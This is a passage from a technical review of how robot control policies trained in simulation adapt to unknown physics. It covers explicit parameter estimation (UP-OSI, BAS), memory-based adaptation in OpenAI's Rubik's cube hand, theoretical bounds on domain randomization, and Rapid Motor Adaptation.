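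They tentatively suggest that the identifier had learned to vary its estimate over time and so switch between behaviours the policy already had, which a constant input of the true pole length cannot do. For instance, a very long pole might need the behaviour for one length while it swings up and the behaviour for another while it balances.

There may also be a simpler cause. The universal policy never received a length of 1.2 m in training, so its response to that input is an extrapolation. The identifier's training labels all lie between 0.2 and 0.8 m, so it was never trained to output 1.2 m. If it outputs something near 0.8 m instead, the policy receives a familiar input and applies the behaviour it learned for the longest poles in training. On either explanation, the estimate is useful because it selects a good behaviour, even if it is a poor measurement of the pole.

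A policy given the true parameters can have the same weakness. *LOAD* (Ren, Zhu and Xiong, 2026) trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot to cross narrow beams while carrying up to 8 kg. One of its simulated policies received the true mass, centre of mass and inertia of the loaded body, but its success rate still fell with payloads of 10 to 12 kg.

If μ is a setting, the agent can choose it by the reward it produces. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2018) keeps the universal policy but drops the identifier. In the target environment, an evolutionary algorithm called CMA tries different values of μ, measures the total reward the policy earns with each, and concentrates its search around the best ones. It never compares μ with the target's physics. But the search needs many trials (30,000 steps in the target environment in several tests), whereas UP-OSI adapts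 while it performs the task. The search also settles on a single μ, so it could not follow the hopper's changing floor.

### Dynamics outside the simulated family

A 1.2 m pole is outside UP-OSI's training range, but the simulator can still represent it. Real machines have delays, flexible parts and forms of friction that a simulator may leave out. In that case no value of μ reproduces the real dynamics, so the estimate has no true value to match.

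Suppose the real cart has a ratio g/m of 1.0 and a drag that slows it by 0.1 m/s² for every m/s of speed, while the simulator has no drag. With a push of u = 1, the cart's first movements from rest fit a ratio of 1.0. At 2 m/s, the same push gives only 80% of the acceleration, which fits a ratio of 0.8. With u = 2 at that speed, the best fit is 0.9. Each estimate correctly predicts the next step under the same push, but 0.8 and 0.9 are not the ratio of the motor gain to the mass. The predictions are also slightly wrong when the policy changes its action. If the policy uses the estimate 0.8 and doubles its push at 2 m/s, the model predicts a velocity change of 0.16 m/s per step, but the actual change is 0.18 m/s.

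UP-OSI updates its parameter estimate at every step. Yu and colleagues saw this as an advantage because a simple family of models can then follow more complicated dynamics by changing parameters along the way. They left open whether UP-OSI would work on a real robot.

Yu, Liu and Turk got mixed results when they tested UP-OSI in 2018. They trained policies in the DART simulator, which prevents colliding bodies from overlapping, and moved them to MuJoCo, which lets the bodies overlap slightly and then pushes them apart. On the half cheetah, UP-OSI did about as well as the reward search, even with an added delay of 50 ms. It failed to transfer on the hopper, and again when they replaced the hopper's rigid foot with a soft one. The reward search succeeded in both cases when training had randomized at least five parameters. With only two, it also failed on the hopper, possibly because the universal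 policy had not learned enough different behaviours to choose from. They conclude that an identifier, which matches new motion to similar motion in the training data, may estimate badly when the gap is large. Even a good estimate might not help, since the best action for the nearest simulated system may be wrong for the real one.

More data does not solve this problem. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a controller π̂ computed from the model that best fits some exploratory data. With high probability, its total cost J satisfies

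J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_control + ½(c_π̂ + c_π′) · H · (ε_model + ε_data)

for any other controller π′. Here ε_control is the amount by which π′ beats π̂ inside the model, and H is a constant that converts prediction error into cost. More data shrinks ε_data toward zero. But ε_model is the error of the best model in the family, which stays the same however much data the agent collects.

The factors c_π̂ and c_π′ measure how much more often each controller visits some state and action than the exploratory data did. The factor for π̂ can be very large, because this controller often visits states and actions where the model wrongly predicts a low cost, and the data usually contain few examples of them. Ross and Bagnell remove this factor from the bound with a method derived from DAgger. Half of each new batch of data comes from exploration and half from running the latest controller on the real system.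 UP-OSI's repair is similar but runs entirely in the simulator, so its training data cannot include errors that only the real dynamics would cause.

Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, tried UP-OSI on a real robot arm, with 31 to 67 unknown parameters instead of four. It never succeeded in reaching for a target or sliding an object across a tilted plate, and they judged its pushing policy too dangerous to test fully. The system had already failed in simulation, with success rates of 0% for reaching and pushing and 22% for sliding, so the reality gap was not the main cause. The average estimation error was 11% to 13% of each parameter's range. Always guessing the midpoint of an evenly distributed parameter would give 25%, so the identifier was better than guessing but not accurate enough. Valassakis and colleagues note that different combinations of parameters can produce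 the same behaviour, as with the cart's g and m. A policy that used no estimate, trained in a simulator that applied random forces, succeeded in 86% of real reaching trials and 81% of pushing trials.

### Fewer parameters, better estimators

Later systems have made explicit estimation work on real robots by estimating a few quantities that matter greatly to the task. *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, BAS, for a four-legged Unitree Go1 that runs between obstacles. A network uses the last 50 observations of the robot's own motion to estimate the payload, the shift in the centre of mass along three axes, and the friction coefficient. In training, the payload change ranges from −2 to 12 kg and the friction coefficient from 0.25 to 1.5.

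In BAS, an agile policy moves the robot toward the goal, and a recovery policy takes over when another network predicts that the robot can no longer reach the goal without a collision. The agile policy and that network both receive the estimates, so the robot can brake earlier when it carries a heavy load.

Zhong and colleagues argue that physical parameters suit such a system because they do not depend on the policy. A 5 kg payload weighs 5 kg whether the robot is sprinting or braking, while a prediction of the robot's motion depends on the policy. The estimate can therefore mean the same thing after control switches from one policy to the other.

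The estimator's evidence still depends on the policy. Zhong and colleagues first trained the estimator alongside the agile policy alone, gradually replacing the true parameters in the policy's input with estimates. When the recovery policy began to alternate with the agile policy, the recent history contained a mixture of motions that was absent from the estimator's training data, and its error in mass exceeded 0.5 kg. They then trained it further on runs of the complete system, which is UP-OSI's remedy applied to a different mismatch. The estimation loss fell from 0.570 to 0.323, and collisions in simulation fell from 3.1% of runs to 1.1%.

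A version with a latent in place of the named parameters collided in 5.6% of runs, and the earlier, non-adaptive system that BAS extends did so in 14.8%. In the experiments on Rapid Motor Adaptation, an earlier method for legged robots, however, explicit estimation did worse than a latent. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the estimates in BAS with random numbers from the same distribution, it collided in every run. They take this as a sign that the policy adapts instead of being cautious everywhere, but it also means that a failed estimator would be dangerous.

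On the real robot, BAS completed 26 of 32 obstacle trials without a collision, compared with 11 of 32 for the non-adaptive system. With a 5 kg payload, the results were 7 of 8 and 1 of 8. Zhong and colleagues caution that the estimates on the real robot, especially of friction, may differ from the true values because the simulation is imperfect. They mainly check whether an estimate moves in the right direction, for example when someone removes an 8 kg payload during a run. A policy trained on simulated friction needs only an estimate that produces the right behaviour, even if it differs from the real friction.

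*PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) adds explicit estimation to a world model, a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe after its actions. It builds on DreamerV2, which trains its policy on runs predicted by such a model. A recurrent network estimates the hidden parameter from states and actions and passes the estimate to the world model. A second output estimates the parameter again from the world model's internal state, and the policy uses this estimate. Training the second output also forces the internal state to retain information about the parameter. As in UP-OSI, the simulator supplies the true values as training labels.

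The five simulated tasks varied the floor friction of a walker (0.05 to 4.5), the mass of a pendulum (0.1 to 2 times normal), the mass of a thrown ball or a sorted object (0.2 to 1 times normal), and the strength of two motors that move a point (1 to 2 times normal). PrivilegedDreamer's average score was 669, compared with 473 for DreamerV2. Its parameter estimates came within 5% of the true value after a few steps. Without the separate recurrent estimator, the average score fell to 473, and the estimates took more than 500 steps to converge in one task and settled on wrong values in another.

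The largest gain came in sorting, where the robot had to move heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right. PrivilegedDreamer scored 555 and the next best method 230. The right action depends on the mass itself, so the policy has to estimate it. In the throwing task, soft actor-critic, which has neither a world model nor an estimator, outscored PrivilegedDreamer by 946 to 789. Byrd and colleagues suspect that the agent had too few steps to estimate the ball's mass and that the model's errors accumulated over the ball's long flight. They also expect the method to have difficulty with real walking robots, whose dynamics may be too sensitive for any setting of the hidden parameters to reproduce.

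Some parameters are hard to estimate even inside the simulated family. In *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2026), a policy earns reward for movements that make the robot's parameters easier to estimate. The error in total mass was about 0.25 kg for robots weighing up to 100 kg. The motors' maximum torque and speed were hardest to identify because the robot did not push its motors to their limits.

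*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) closely follows UP-OSI in separating parameter estimation from control. One network estimates the Go2's joint limits and trunk mass from 0.4 seconds of motion and passes them to a policy whose weights stay fixed. With a 5 kg payload, the real robot succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, compared with none when the policy received the standard robot's parameters. In simulation, the system generally outperformed a single network that mapped the motion history directly to actions. Yu and colleagues had conjectured in 2017 that splitting the problem into two networks would make learning more efficient.

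The policy can also use its history in ways that an estimate of mass does not capture. In simulation, on an 8 cm beam with an 8 kg payload, Ren and colleagues measured a success rate of 42% for a policy with neither memory nor estimates, 62% for one with estimated inertial parameters, and 79% for one with the true parameters. A policy with a learned summary of its recent motion but no physical estimates reached 92%, and one with both reached 95%.

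## Adapting through memory: OpenAI's robot hand

A policy with memory can adapt to hidden physics even if no part of it estimates a physical parameter. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known example from the AI company OpenAI, a five-fingered robot hand whose control policy learned entirely in simulation.

A standard solver program chooses the moves, and the policy carries them out one at a time. Each move either turns the top face by 90 degrees or flips the whole cube so that another face is on top. Every 0.08 seconds, the policy receives noisy measurements of the fingertips and the cube, along with the current goal, and chooses a small movement for each of 20 joints. It never receives the cube's size or mass, the friction or any other physical parameter, and it earns no reward for estimating them.

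The policy's memory is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries an internal state from each time step to the next. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so anything the policy learns about a particular cube has to be stored in that state. The state also has other uses. For example, the inputs include positions but not velocities, so the policy needs earlier measurements to work out how fast the cube is moving.

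### A widening range of simulators

Akkaya and colleagues trained the policy with domain randomization, using an algorithm to widen the ranges as the policy improved rather than choosing them by hand. They call this automatic domain randomization (ADR). The randomized quantities include the cube's size, friction, gravity, and delays and slack in the motors.

The simulator draws each parameter uniformly between a lower and an upper bound. Both bounds start at the same value, which is based on measurements of the real robot. In some episodes, ADR sets one randomly chosen parameter to one of its bounds and draws the others as usual. After enough episodes at the same bound, it averages the number of goals the policy reached in them. If the average is above an upper threshold, ADR moves that bound outward, and if it is below a lower threshold, inward.

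The idea is that a network of limited size cannot memorize a separate solution for every environment in such a wide range, so it has to learn to adapt. Training took several months and covered about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

On the real hand, a full scramble took 43 turns and flips, which is as hard as solving a scrambled cube. In ten trials, the best policy completed an average of 26.8 of these steps, getting at least halfway in six trials and finishing in two. A policy trained for two weeks with manually chosen ranges averaged 1.8 steps, and one trained for the same time with ADR averaged 3.8.

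### Fifty flips

To test whether the policy learns about its environment as it acts, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials consisting only of cube flips, with up to 50 per trial. Flip times fell over the first few flips and settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took. The policy was also much more likely to fail early in a trial than later.

The timing includes only trials that reached 50 flips, because otherwise the average time per flip could fall without any learning. Suppose half the environments are easy, where flips take 3 seconds and never fail, and half are hard, where flips take 6 seconds and fail 10% of the time. The first flip takes 4.5 seconds on average. By the 11th, about two thirds of the hard trials have ended, so the average drops to 3.8 seconds even though the policy is no faster in any environment. Timing only completed trials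 keeps the set of environments the same from the first flip to the last. It also leaves out the environments that the policy handled worst, so Akkaya and colleagues report failure rates separately.

They then disturbed the trials after the 10th and 30th flips in one of three ways.

Wiping the memory resets the LSTM's state but leaves the physics and the positions of the hand and cube unchanged. After a wipe, flip time rose sharply and then fell. Only the memory had changed, so its loss must have caused the delay. The spike was much smaller than the delay at the start of a trial, because a trial starts with the cube in a random position, whereas a hand that has just completed a flip already holds the cube well. Some of the 1.6-second improvement therefore comes from a better grip rather than from learning about the physics. The better grip also explains why failures stayed close to zero after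 a wipe. A wipe also removes information about the cube's motion, but a few new measurements should be enough to recover that.

**Resampling the dynamics** draws new values for all the randomized parameters but keeps the memory and the positions. Flip time again rose and then fell, but the policy failed more often than after a memory wipe. Akkaya and colleagues think the policy was still choosing actions that suited the old physics, which would mean that outdated information did more harm than having none. UP-OSI avoids much of this problem by using only the last three steps, while an LSTM has to learn when to discard what it has stored.

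One perturbation stopped a randomly chosen joint from moving. When the joint was broken from the beginning, the policy kept improving over all 50 flips but never did as well as with an intact hand. When the joint broke during the trial, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but performance remained slightly worse than in trials that began with the broken joint. This may be because the LSTM retained information about the intact hand, or because the policy had at least ten fewer flips to learn about the broken one.

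### What the LSTM's state contains

Akkaya and colleagues also trained probes to read physical parameters from the LSTM's state. Each probe predicted whether a parameter was above or below its average value, so guessing would be right half the time. The probes did little better than guessing at the start of a trial. As the trial went on, accuracy rose to over 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for its mass.

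OpenAI's researchers suggest that the state holds more information about the parameters that matter more to the task, since a cube's size affects the difficulty of turning a face more than its mass does. Another policy, trained to reorient a plain block, stored more information about mass. That policy tosses the block around and has to avoid pushing too hard, whereas the Rubik's cube policy moves the cube more deliberately. Excitation could also explain this difference, because tossing an object reveals more about its mass than turning it slowly does.

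Another probe gave a probability for each of eight equal bins covering the range of cube sizes. Its uncertainty fell from 3 bits, the value for guessing, to about 2 bits and then levelled off. Most of the fall came in the first 5 seconds, about the length of the first flip. Two bits is the uncertainty of a choice between four equally likely bins, so the estimate was still rough. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the policy stores only as much information as it needs. The remaining uncertainty could also come from the noisy measurements or from the probe itself, which they trained only on states recorded 4.8 seconds into a trial.

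Policies trained on wider ranges stored more about the cube's size. The above-or-below probe was right 68%, 75%, 79% and 83% of the time across four block policies, ordered from the narrowest training range to the widest. However, the first three policies are snapshots from a single training run, so those with wider ranges had also trained for longer.

### Why the best policy needs memory

Domain randomization can teach a policy to identify its environment without an explicit objective for doing so, because identifying the environment leads to higher rewards. A randomized simulator presents the policy with a latent MDP, which *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) defines as a contextual MDP in which one of M contexts is chosen at random for each episode.

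In a latent MDP, the best action generally depends on the history as well as the current state, because the history gives evidence about the context. Kwon and colleagues note that the best memoryless policy gets at least 1/M of the reward of the best policy with memory. An agent can guarantee this by always acting as if it were in the MDP with the highest achievable reward. Sometimes no memoryless policy can do better, as in Biedenkapp's example of two contexts where opposite actions are best.

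*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) gives similar examples from control theory, in which no fixed linear rule from state to action can stabilize every linear system in a collection, but a controller that also uses a short history can.

### How much the policy loses

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) calculate how well such a policy can do in the real world without any real training data. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average reward over all the simulators. Its loss is how far its expected total reward over an H-step episode in the real environment falls below that of the best policy for that environment. The reward per step is at most 1, so the loss is at most H.

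The loss depends mainly on three conditions:

| Conditions on the simulators | Growth of the loss with H |
|---|---|
| Finitely many, separated, with bounded travel time | at most log³ H |
| Finitely many, with bounded travel time | at most √H, ignoring logarithmic factors |
| No bound on travel time | can be proportional to H |

Bounded travel time means that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, if it chooses its actions well. Without this condition, a single mistake can be permanent. Suppose the context determines which of two doors leads to a steady reward and which leads to a dead end. Memory can't help the agent choose, because the agent finds out only after going through a door. A dropped cube is also a dead end if nobody puts it back. In OpenAI's tests, dropping the cube ended the trial, so the bounds for recoverable mistakes do not cover drops.

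Separation means that the agent can tell any two simulators apart somewhere. Chen and colleagues call a set δ-separated if, for every two MDPs in it, there is at least one state and action for which

Σ |p₁(s′ | s, a) − p₂(s′ | s, a)| ≥ δ

where the sum runs over all next states. This distance is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 2 if they have no outcome in common. For the carts with ratios of 1.0 and 1.2, it is 0.32 at u = 1 and 0.62 at u = 2, but zero at u = 0. One revealing state and action is enough, because the agent can travel there and repeat the test.

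With separation, the full bound is

loss = O(D · M³ · log(MH) · log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴)

where S is the number of states. The proof starts with a simple policy that visits the revealing states, eliminates simulators that fit the evidence badly, and then follows the best policy for the one that remains. A wrong identification could cost up to H, so its probability has to be no more than about 1/H. That probability shrinks exponentially with the number of revealing transitions, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of H. Lengthening the episode from 1,000 steps to a million roughly doubles the evidence needed.

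The policy from domain randomization may not behave like this simple one, but it can't do much worse. If the simple policy loses at most C in every simulator, then the policy with the highest average reward loses at most C on average. Losses are never negative, so it loses at most M·C in any one of the M simulators. The factor of M is there because the policy might do badly in one simulator in order to do slightly better in the others.

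Without separation, some simulators may be too similar to tell apart within an episode, but confusing similar simulators tends to lose less reward. Suppose the agent loses x per step by acting as if it were in the wrong simulator. Evidence accumulates in proportion to the square of the difference between the simulators, so the agent needs about 1/x² steps to discover its mistake and loses about 1/x in total. The total loss is largest, at about √H, when the difference takes the whole episode of H steps to detect, which happens when x is about 1/√H. For an episode of 10,000 steps, the loss is about 100, or 0.01 per step, leaving out constant factors. Chen and colleagues prove that no policy can avoid a loss of this order on every set of simulators.

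### Stronger separation for shorter episodes

Kwon and colleagues use a stronger form of separation, in which any two MDPs must differ by at least δ for every state and action, counting differences in reward as well as in the next state. If reward depends only on velocity and push, the two carts fail this condition because they behave identically at u = 0. When the condition holds, every step helps distinguish the MDPs, whatever the agent does. Episodes can then be short, because their length needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of states. Under the weaker condition, the agent may first have to reach a state where the MDPs differ.

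Kwon and colleagues' agent also has a harder problem, since it has to learn the M environments from experience as well as recognize them. Without further assumptions, the number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially with M. In their worst case, which resembles a combination lock, only one sequence of M actions earns a reward, in only one of the contexts, and the agent learns nothing from a wrong sequence. But they prove that even without separation, a manageable number of episodes is enough if the agent finds out the context at the end of each one. A simulator can always supply this information because it sets the context.

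### When the real environment is not in the set

All of Chen and colleagues' guarantees assume that one of the simulators matches the real environment exactly. OpenAI's hand does not meet this condition. Akkaya and colleagues considered it impossible to simulate a Rubik's cube accurately and aimed for only a rough match to its dynamics.

OpenAI's tests with the plain block show how much the training range matters. OpenAI trained two policies with the same LSTM architecture for the same time, one with hand-chosen ranges and one with ADR. In simulation, they averaged 42.5 and 40.5 goals in a row, respectively, out of a maximum of 50. On the real hand, they averaged 2.7 and 13.3. Memory was of little use to the policy with hand-chosen ranges, presumably because the real hand behaved too differently from anything in its training.

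When parameters are continuous, the chance of drawing the exact real values is zero, so Chen and colleagues extend their bound by assuming that the policy earns similar rewards in environments close to the real one. The main term of the bound is then divided by the probability that the simulator draws such an environment. If five parameters must each fall within a tenth of their range, that probability is 1 in 100,000, and the bound exceeds H unless episodes are extremely long. The hand did better with wider ranges, so this worst-case bound is a poor guide to how wide to make them.

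Recordings from the real system can narrow the range. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that fits the distribution of simulator parameters to real transitions before training the policy. It chooses the mean μ and covariance Σ of a normal distribution over the parameters ξ to maximize

Σᵢ log E[p(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from N(μ, Σ)

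where the sum runs over the recorded transitions. They prove that, as the amount of data grows, the fitted distribution converges to a single point at the true parameters. This requires the real system to belong to the simulated family and the data to identify its parameters, along with some technical conditions. With enough data, more than half of the simulated environments are then as close to the real one as desired, so the probability that divides Chen and colleagues' bound is no longer tiny. Fickinger and colleagues also tighten the bound for separated simulators, so that the loss grows with log H instead of log³ H.

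If the recordings do not identify the parameters, the method converges only to the set of distributions that explain the data equally well. For the cart, that set would include every combination of motor gain and mass with the right ratio. If the real system is outside the simulated family, the method settles on the closest fit. The guarantees do not cover how many recordings are enough. A policy trained on a distribution that has nearly shrunk to a point also gains little from learning to adapt, which could be a problem if the robot later changes.

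### Testing for posterior sampling

The hand belongs to a larger group of systems that adapt without changing their weights. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li et al., 2026), a survey of such systems, uses the term history-based adaptation for inferring the task or the dynamics from a memory of past interaction. Many newer systems replace the LSTM with a transformer, which reads the history as a sequence. In reinforcement learning, this approach is called in-context reinforcement learning.

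Some theoretical results suggest that these networks learn posterior sampling, a form of Bayesian inference. A posterior sampler draws one environment at random, according to how probable each is given the history so far, and takes the best action for that environment. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained networks do this by studying the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns from many simulated environments to predict the best action from a history. The ideal prediction is each action's probability of being best given that history, so choosing actions with those probabilities is posterior sampling. But this argument assumes unlimited training data and a sufficiently powerful network.

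They used three types of bandits, simple problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, or arms, with unknown average rewards. Bandits have no states, so the agent has to infer rewards rather than dynamics. The three types had normally distributed rewards, rewards of 0 or 1, and rewards that depended linearly on known features of the arms. For each type, any posterior sampler must have two properties.

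One is that its choices depend only on how often it has tried each arm and the total reward from each. Chen, Du and colleagues therefore changed histories without changing these totals, by sorting the entries by reward or by replacing individual rewards while keeping each arm's average the same. Each test used 5,000 environments and compared the network's action probabilities before and after the change. DPT failed all the tests, with p-values no higher than 0.00023, and so did two variants that also predict rewards. With so many environments, even a small systematic difference produces a tiny p-value, so these values do not measure the size of the differences.

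The other property is that a posterior sampler's probabilities must stay the same on average across the futures it predicts. If it now gives an arm a 30% chance of being the best, its later probabilities for that arm must average 30%. Chen, Du and colleagues tested this by having the variants generate 5,000 continuations of a history from their own predictions. DPT′, the variant that predicts the best arm and its reward, failed every test, but this result is hard to interpret because rewards predicted for the best arm will tend to be too high for an arm that only might be the best. The other variant, GDPT, avoids this problem by learning to predict the next action and reward in recorded runs of a posterior sampler. It failed all but two of its tests, both with rewards of 0 or 1 and with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094.

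Sensitivity to the order of the history was not the main cause of the failures. Chen, Du and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that order could not affect their output. Both then passed the sorting test by design, but they still failed every reward-replacement test, and DPT′ again failed every test for drift.

They conclude that these networks may not be posterior samplers in practice. The networks were small, with only four layers, and larger ones might sample more accurately. But a network can make good decisions without being an exact posterior sampler. On the bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT lost almost the same amount of reward while learning as a true posterior sampler did.

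## A learned summary in place of parameters: Rapid Motor Adaptation

OpenAI's hand policy had to learn from reward alone what to store in its memory, whereas Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) gives the network that reads the history an explicit training target. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated robot's walking policy the true physical parameters, which it learned to compress into a short summary. They then trained a second network to predict that summary from recent motion, because a real robot has no access to the parameters. They used the Unitree A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot with 12 motors, which walked without cameras.

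### Learning the summary, then predicting it

In the first phase of training, the simulator supplies a vector e of 17 environment values: three for the payload's mass and position, 12 for the strengths of individual motors, one for friction and one for the height of the ground. A small neural network, the encoder μ, compresses them into a latent z = μ(e) of eight numbers. The policy takes z, the robot's state and its previous action, and outputs a target angle for each joint. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, with rewards for moving forward and penalties for wasted effort, jerky movement and hard footfalls. The encoder isn't trained to reproduce the 17 values, so z needs to hold only what helps the robot walk.

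In the second phase, the encoder and policy stay fixed. An adaptation module reads the last 50 states and actions, which cover 0.5 seconds, and outputs ẑ, an estimate of the encoder's output z. Training minimizes ‖ẑ − z‖². The policy controls the robot using ẑ during this training, so the module learns from motion caused by its own errors, as UP-OSI's identifier does. The first phase took about a day on a desktop computer, and the second took three hours.

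On the real robot, the policy chooses joint targets 100 times a second, and the module updates ẑ 10 times a second. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single policy that took the whole history as input, but in simulation it walked unnaturally and performed poorly.

A method that uses a window of history cannot adapt until the window has filled. *TAM* (2026), which adapts the motor torques of robot arms, therefore leaves them uncorrected for about the first 0.5 seconds.

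### Why the joints reveal the physics

The history is informative because the joints do not go exactly where the policy sends them. On the A1, a simple controller in each joint applies the torque

τ = 55·(q̂ − q) − 0.8·q̇

where q̂ is the target angle, q the actual angle and q̇ the joint's speed. Suppose a joint has to hold up a load that requires 5.5 N·m. At rest, the controller supplies that much only when the joint has sagged 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, below its target. A heavier load makes it sag further. A slipping foot also changes the motion, because the leg meets less resistance than it would on firm ground. The adaptation module receives both the commands and the resulting motion, so it can learn how the difference between them depends on the physics.

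### Results in simulation

Kumar and colleagues tested three separately trained policies for 1,000 episodes each. The test conditions covered slightly wider ranges than in training. For example, payloads went up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg. The simulator also drew new physical parameters about once a second.

| What the policy received | Success rate | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| True latent | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
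| Latent estimated by RMA | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| No context (robust policy) | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Estimates of the physical parameters | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| RMA with adaptation switched off | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| Latent found by search in the test environment | 41.7% | 0.95 m |

Adaptation closed almost 90% of the gap between RMA's policy with the module switched off and the same policy with the true latent. With the module off, the policy did worse than the robust policy, probably because it had learned to rely on the latent. Searching for a good latent took 40,000 steps of experience, far too slow for physics that changed every second.

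Kumar and colleagues conclude from the 56.5% that estimating the physical parameters is difficult and unnecessary. But their estimator had to predict all 17 values, including a separate strength for each motor. Zhong and colleagues' BAS system estimated only five quantities and had fewer collisions than a version with a latent. Kumar and colleagues also give no result for a policy that received the 17 true values, so it is unclear how much of the deficit came from bad estimates.

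### Heavy loads and an oily floor

Kumar and colleagues put weights on the back of a real A1 robot and had it walk 3 metres. With RMA, it had a high success rate carrying up to 12 kg, which is equal to its own weight and twice the heaviest payload in training. With the adaptation module off, it rarely fell but stopped moving forward when the load exceeded 8 kg. With the manufacturer's controller, it began to struggle at 8 kg, and it sagged and eventually fell as the load increased.

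For these results, Kumar and colleagues ran five trials per method, or only two if the robot failed badly, to avoid damaging it. A robot with a true success rate of 55% would succeed in all five trials about one time in 20.

In another test, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic wrapped around its feet, and succeeded in 90% of runs. Kumar and colleagues plot two of the eight entries of ẑ during one of these runs. Both changed when the robot began to slip, about 2 seconds in. The robot then recovered roughly its original stepping rhythm, but the two entries stayed at their new values. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as ẑ still reflecting the slippery floor. However, the knee torque also settled at a higher level, so the entries could reflect the new way of walking as much as the friction. A similar plot shows a lasting change in two other entries after someone threw a 5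 kg sandbag onto the robot's back.

### Parameters with the same effect

Kumar and colleagues suggest that RMA avoids some identifiability problems because the latent does not have to distinguish parameters that have the same effect on the robot's motion. The latent also does not have to be physically correct, as long as it leads to the right action.

In the sagging joint example, the 5.5 N·m load makes the joint sag by 0.111 radians if the motor delivers only 90% of the commanded torque. A 6.1 N·m load on a full-strength motor has the same effect. These cases look identical in any record of the joint at rest, but the right response to both is to aim 0.111 radians higher. The latent therefore needs to hold only the ratio of load to motor strength, as with g/m for the cart.

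For the same reason, the latent does not identify the cause. Even with a perfect probe, an engineer could not learn from it whether to lighten the load or replace the motor.

Reinforcement learning does not require the encoder to separate cases that need the same action, but it does not require the encoder to merge them either, which can cause errors in the second phase. If the encoder outputs −1 for the weak motor and +1 for the heavy load, the policy can respond correctly to both and lose no reward in the first phase. In the second phase, the two cases produce identical histories, so the adaptation module minimizes its error by predicting the average, 0. The policy may respond to 0 with a quite different action. Compressing 17 values into eight makes this less likely but does not prevent it.

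*Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* raises a related objection, that RMA's encoder can place cases with similar effects at arbitrary distances from each other. The paper varies only the body mass of a simulated two-legged walker and plots RMA's estimated latents in two dimensions. The points are scattered in no clear order, though plots of this kind can distort distances. The paper's own method learns a latent by predicting the next state, with an extra loss that pulls together histories recorded under the same physics and pushes others apart.

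For physics within the training range, this method earned more reward than RMA on three of four simulated robots, including the walker (4,884 against 3,194), and less on the half cheetah (5,799 against 6,636). On the walker, RMA earned no more with the true latent (3,132) than with the estimate, so errors in predicting the latent do not explain its lower score there.

### When the history does not determine the latent

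Prediction errors mattered more on Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot. In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder to compress 147 environment values into a latent of eight numbers, and an adaptation module to predict that latent from about 2 seconds of history. The module's error never became small enough, and they concluded that the latent might not be fully observable from the history.

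In that case, training the module further cannot remove the error. Suppose the latent is −1 on ice, 0 on an ordinary floor and +1 on a rough one. Until the robot's feet slip or grip, its history may fit all three floors, so the module outputs something near 0. The policy was trained only on exact latents, so it walks as if the floor were certainly ordinary.

A-RMA addresses this with a third training phase, in which reinforcement learning continues to train the policy on ẑ instead of z while the adaptation module stays fixed. The policy can then learn that an estimate near 0 sometimes means the floor is unknown, and walk more carefully. A-RMA therefore trains the policy on the estimator's mistakes, while UP-OSI and RMA train only the estimator on them.

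In simulated episodes of up to 20 seconds, Cassie stayed up for an average of 11.4 seconds with RMA and 14.0 with A-RMA, compared with 14.2 when the policy received the true latent. The jerkiness of its joints fell by two thirds. Each average covers only 10 episodes, so the size of the gain is uncertain. When the latent stayed fixed at its first estimate, the average was 7.1 seconds. This comparison probably overstates the value of continual updates, because the first estimate is based on almost no motion.

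In a second, more accurate simulator, fine-tuning did not let Cassie handle slipperier floors. Both RMA and A-RMA kept it upright down to a friction coefficient of 0.2, compared with 0.3 for a policy without a latent. With A-RMA, the real robot towed a wheeled load of about 40 kg and walked over wet plastic, soft foam and planks. Kumar, Li and colleagues repeated the towing and rough-ground tests only twice, and did not run RMA on the real robot for comparison.

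Fu, Cheng and Pathak (2022), in *Deep Whole-Body Control*, modified the encoder instead. They trained the encoder, policy and adaptation module at the same time and added a penalty to the encoder's training:

λ·‖z − ẑ‖

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The penalty discourages latents that the module cannot predict. If the encoder outputs −1 for the weak motor and +1 for the heavy load, and the module can only predict 0 for both, the penalty pushes both latents toward 0. If the two cases need different actions, the reward still favours keeping their latents apart.

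In simulation, on a four-legged robot with an arm, the average distance between z and ẑ was 0.31 with RMA and 0.0002 with this method. The share of episodes without a fall rose from 95.2% to 97.4%. Shrinking every latent would also reduce the distance, so the smaller distance alone is not conclusive. But a policy given the true latents did almost as well with the penalty (97.8%) as without it (98.3%), so the encoder had lost little useful information.

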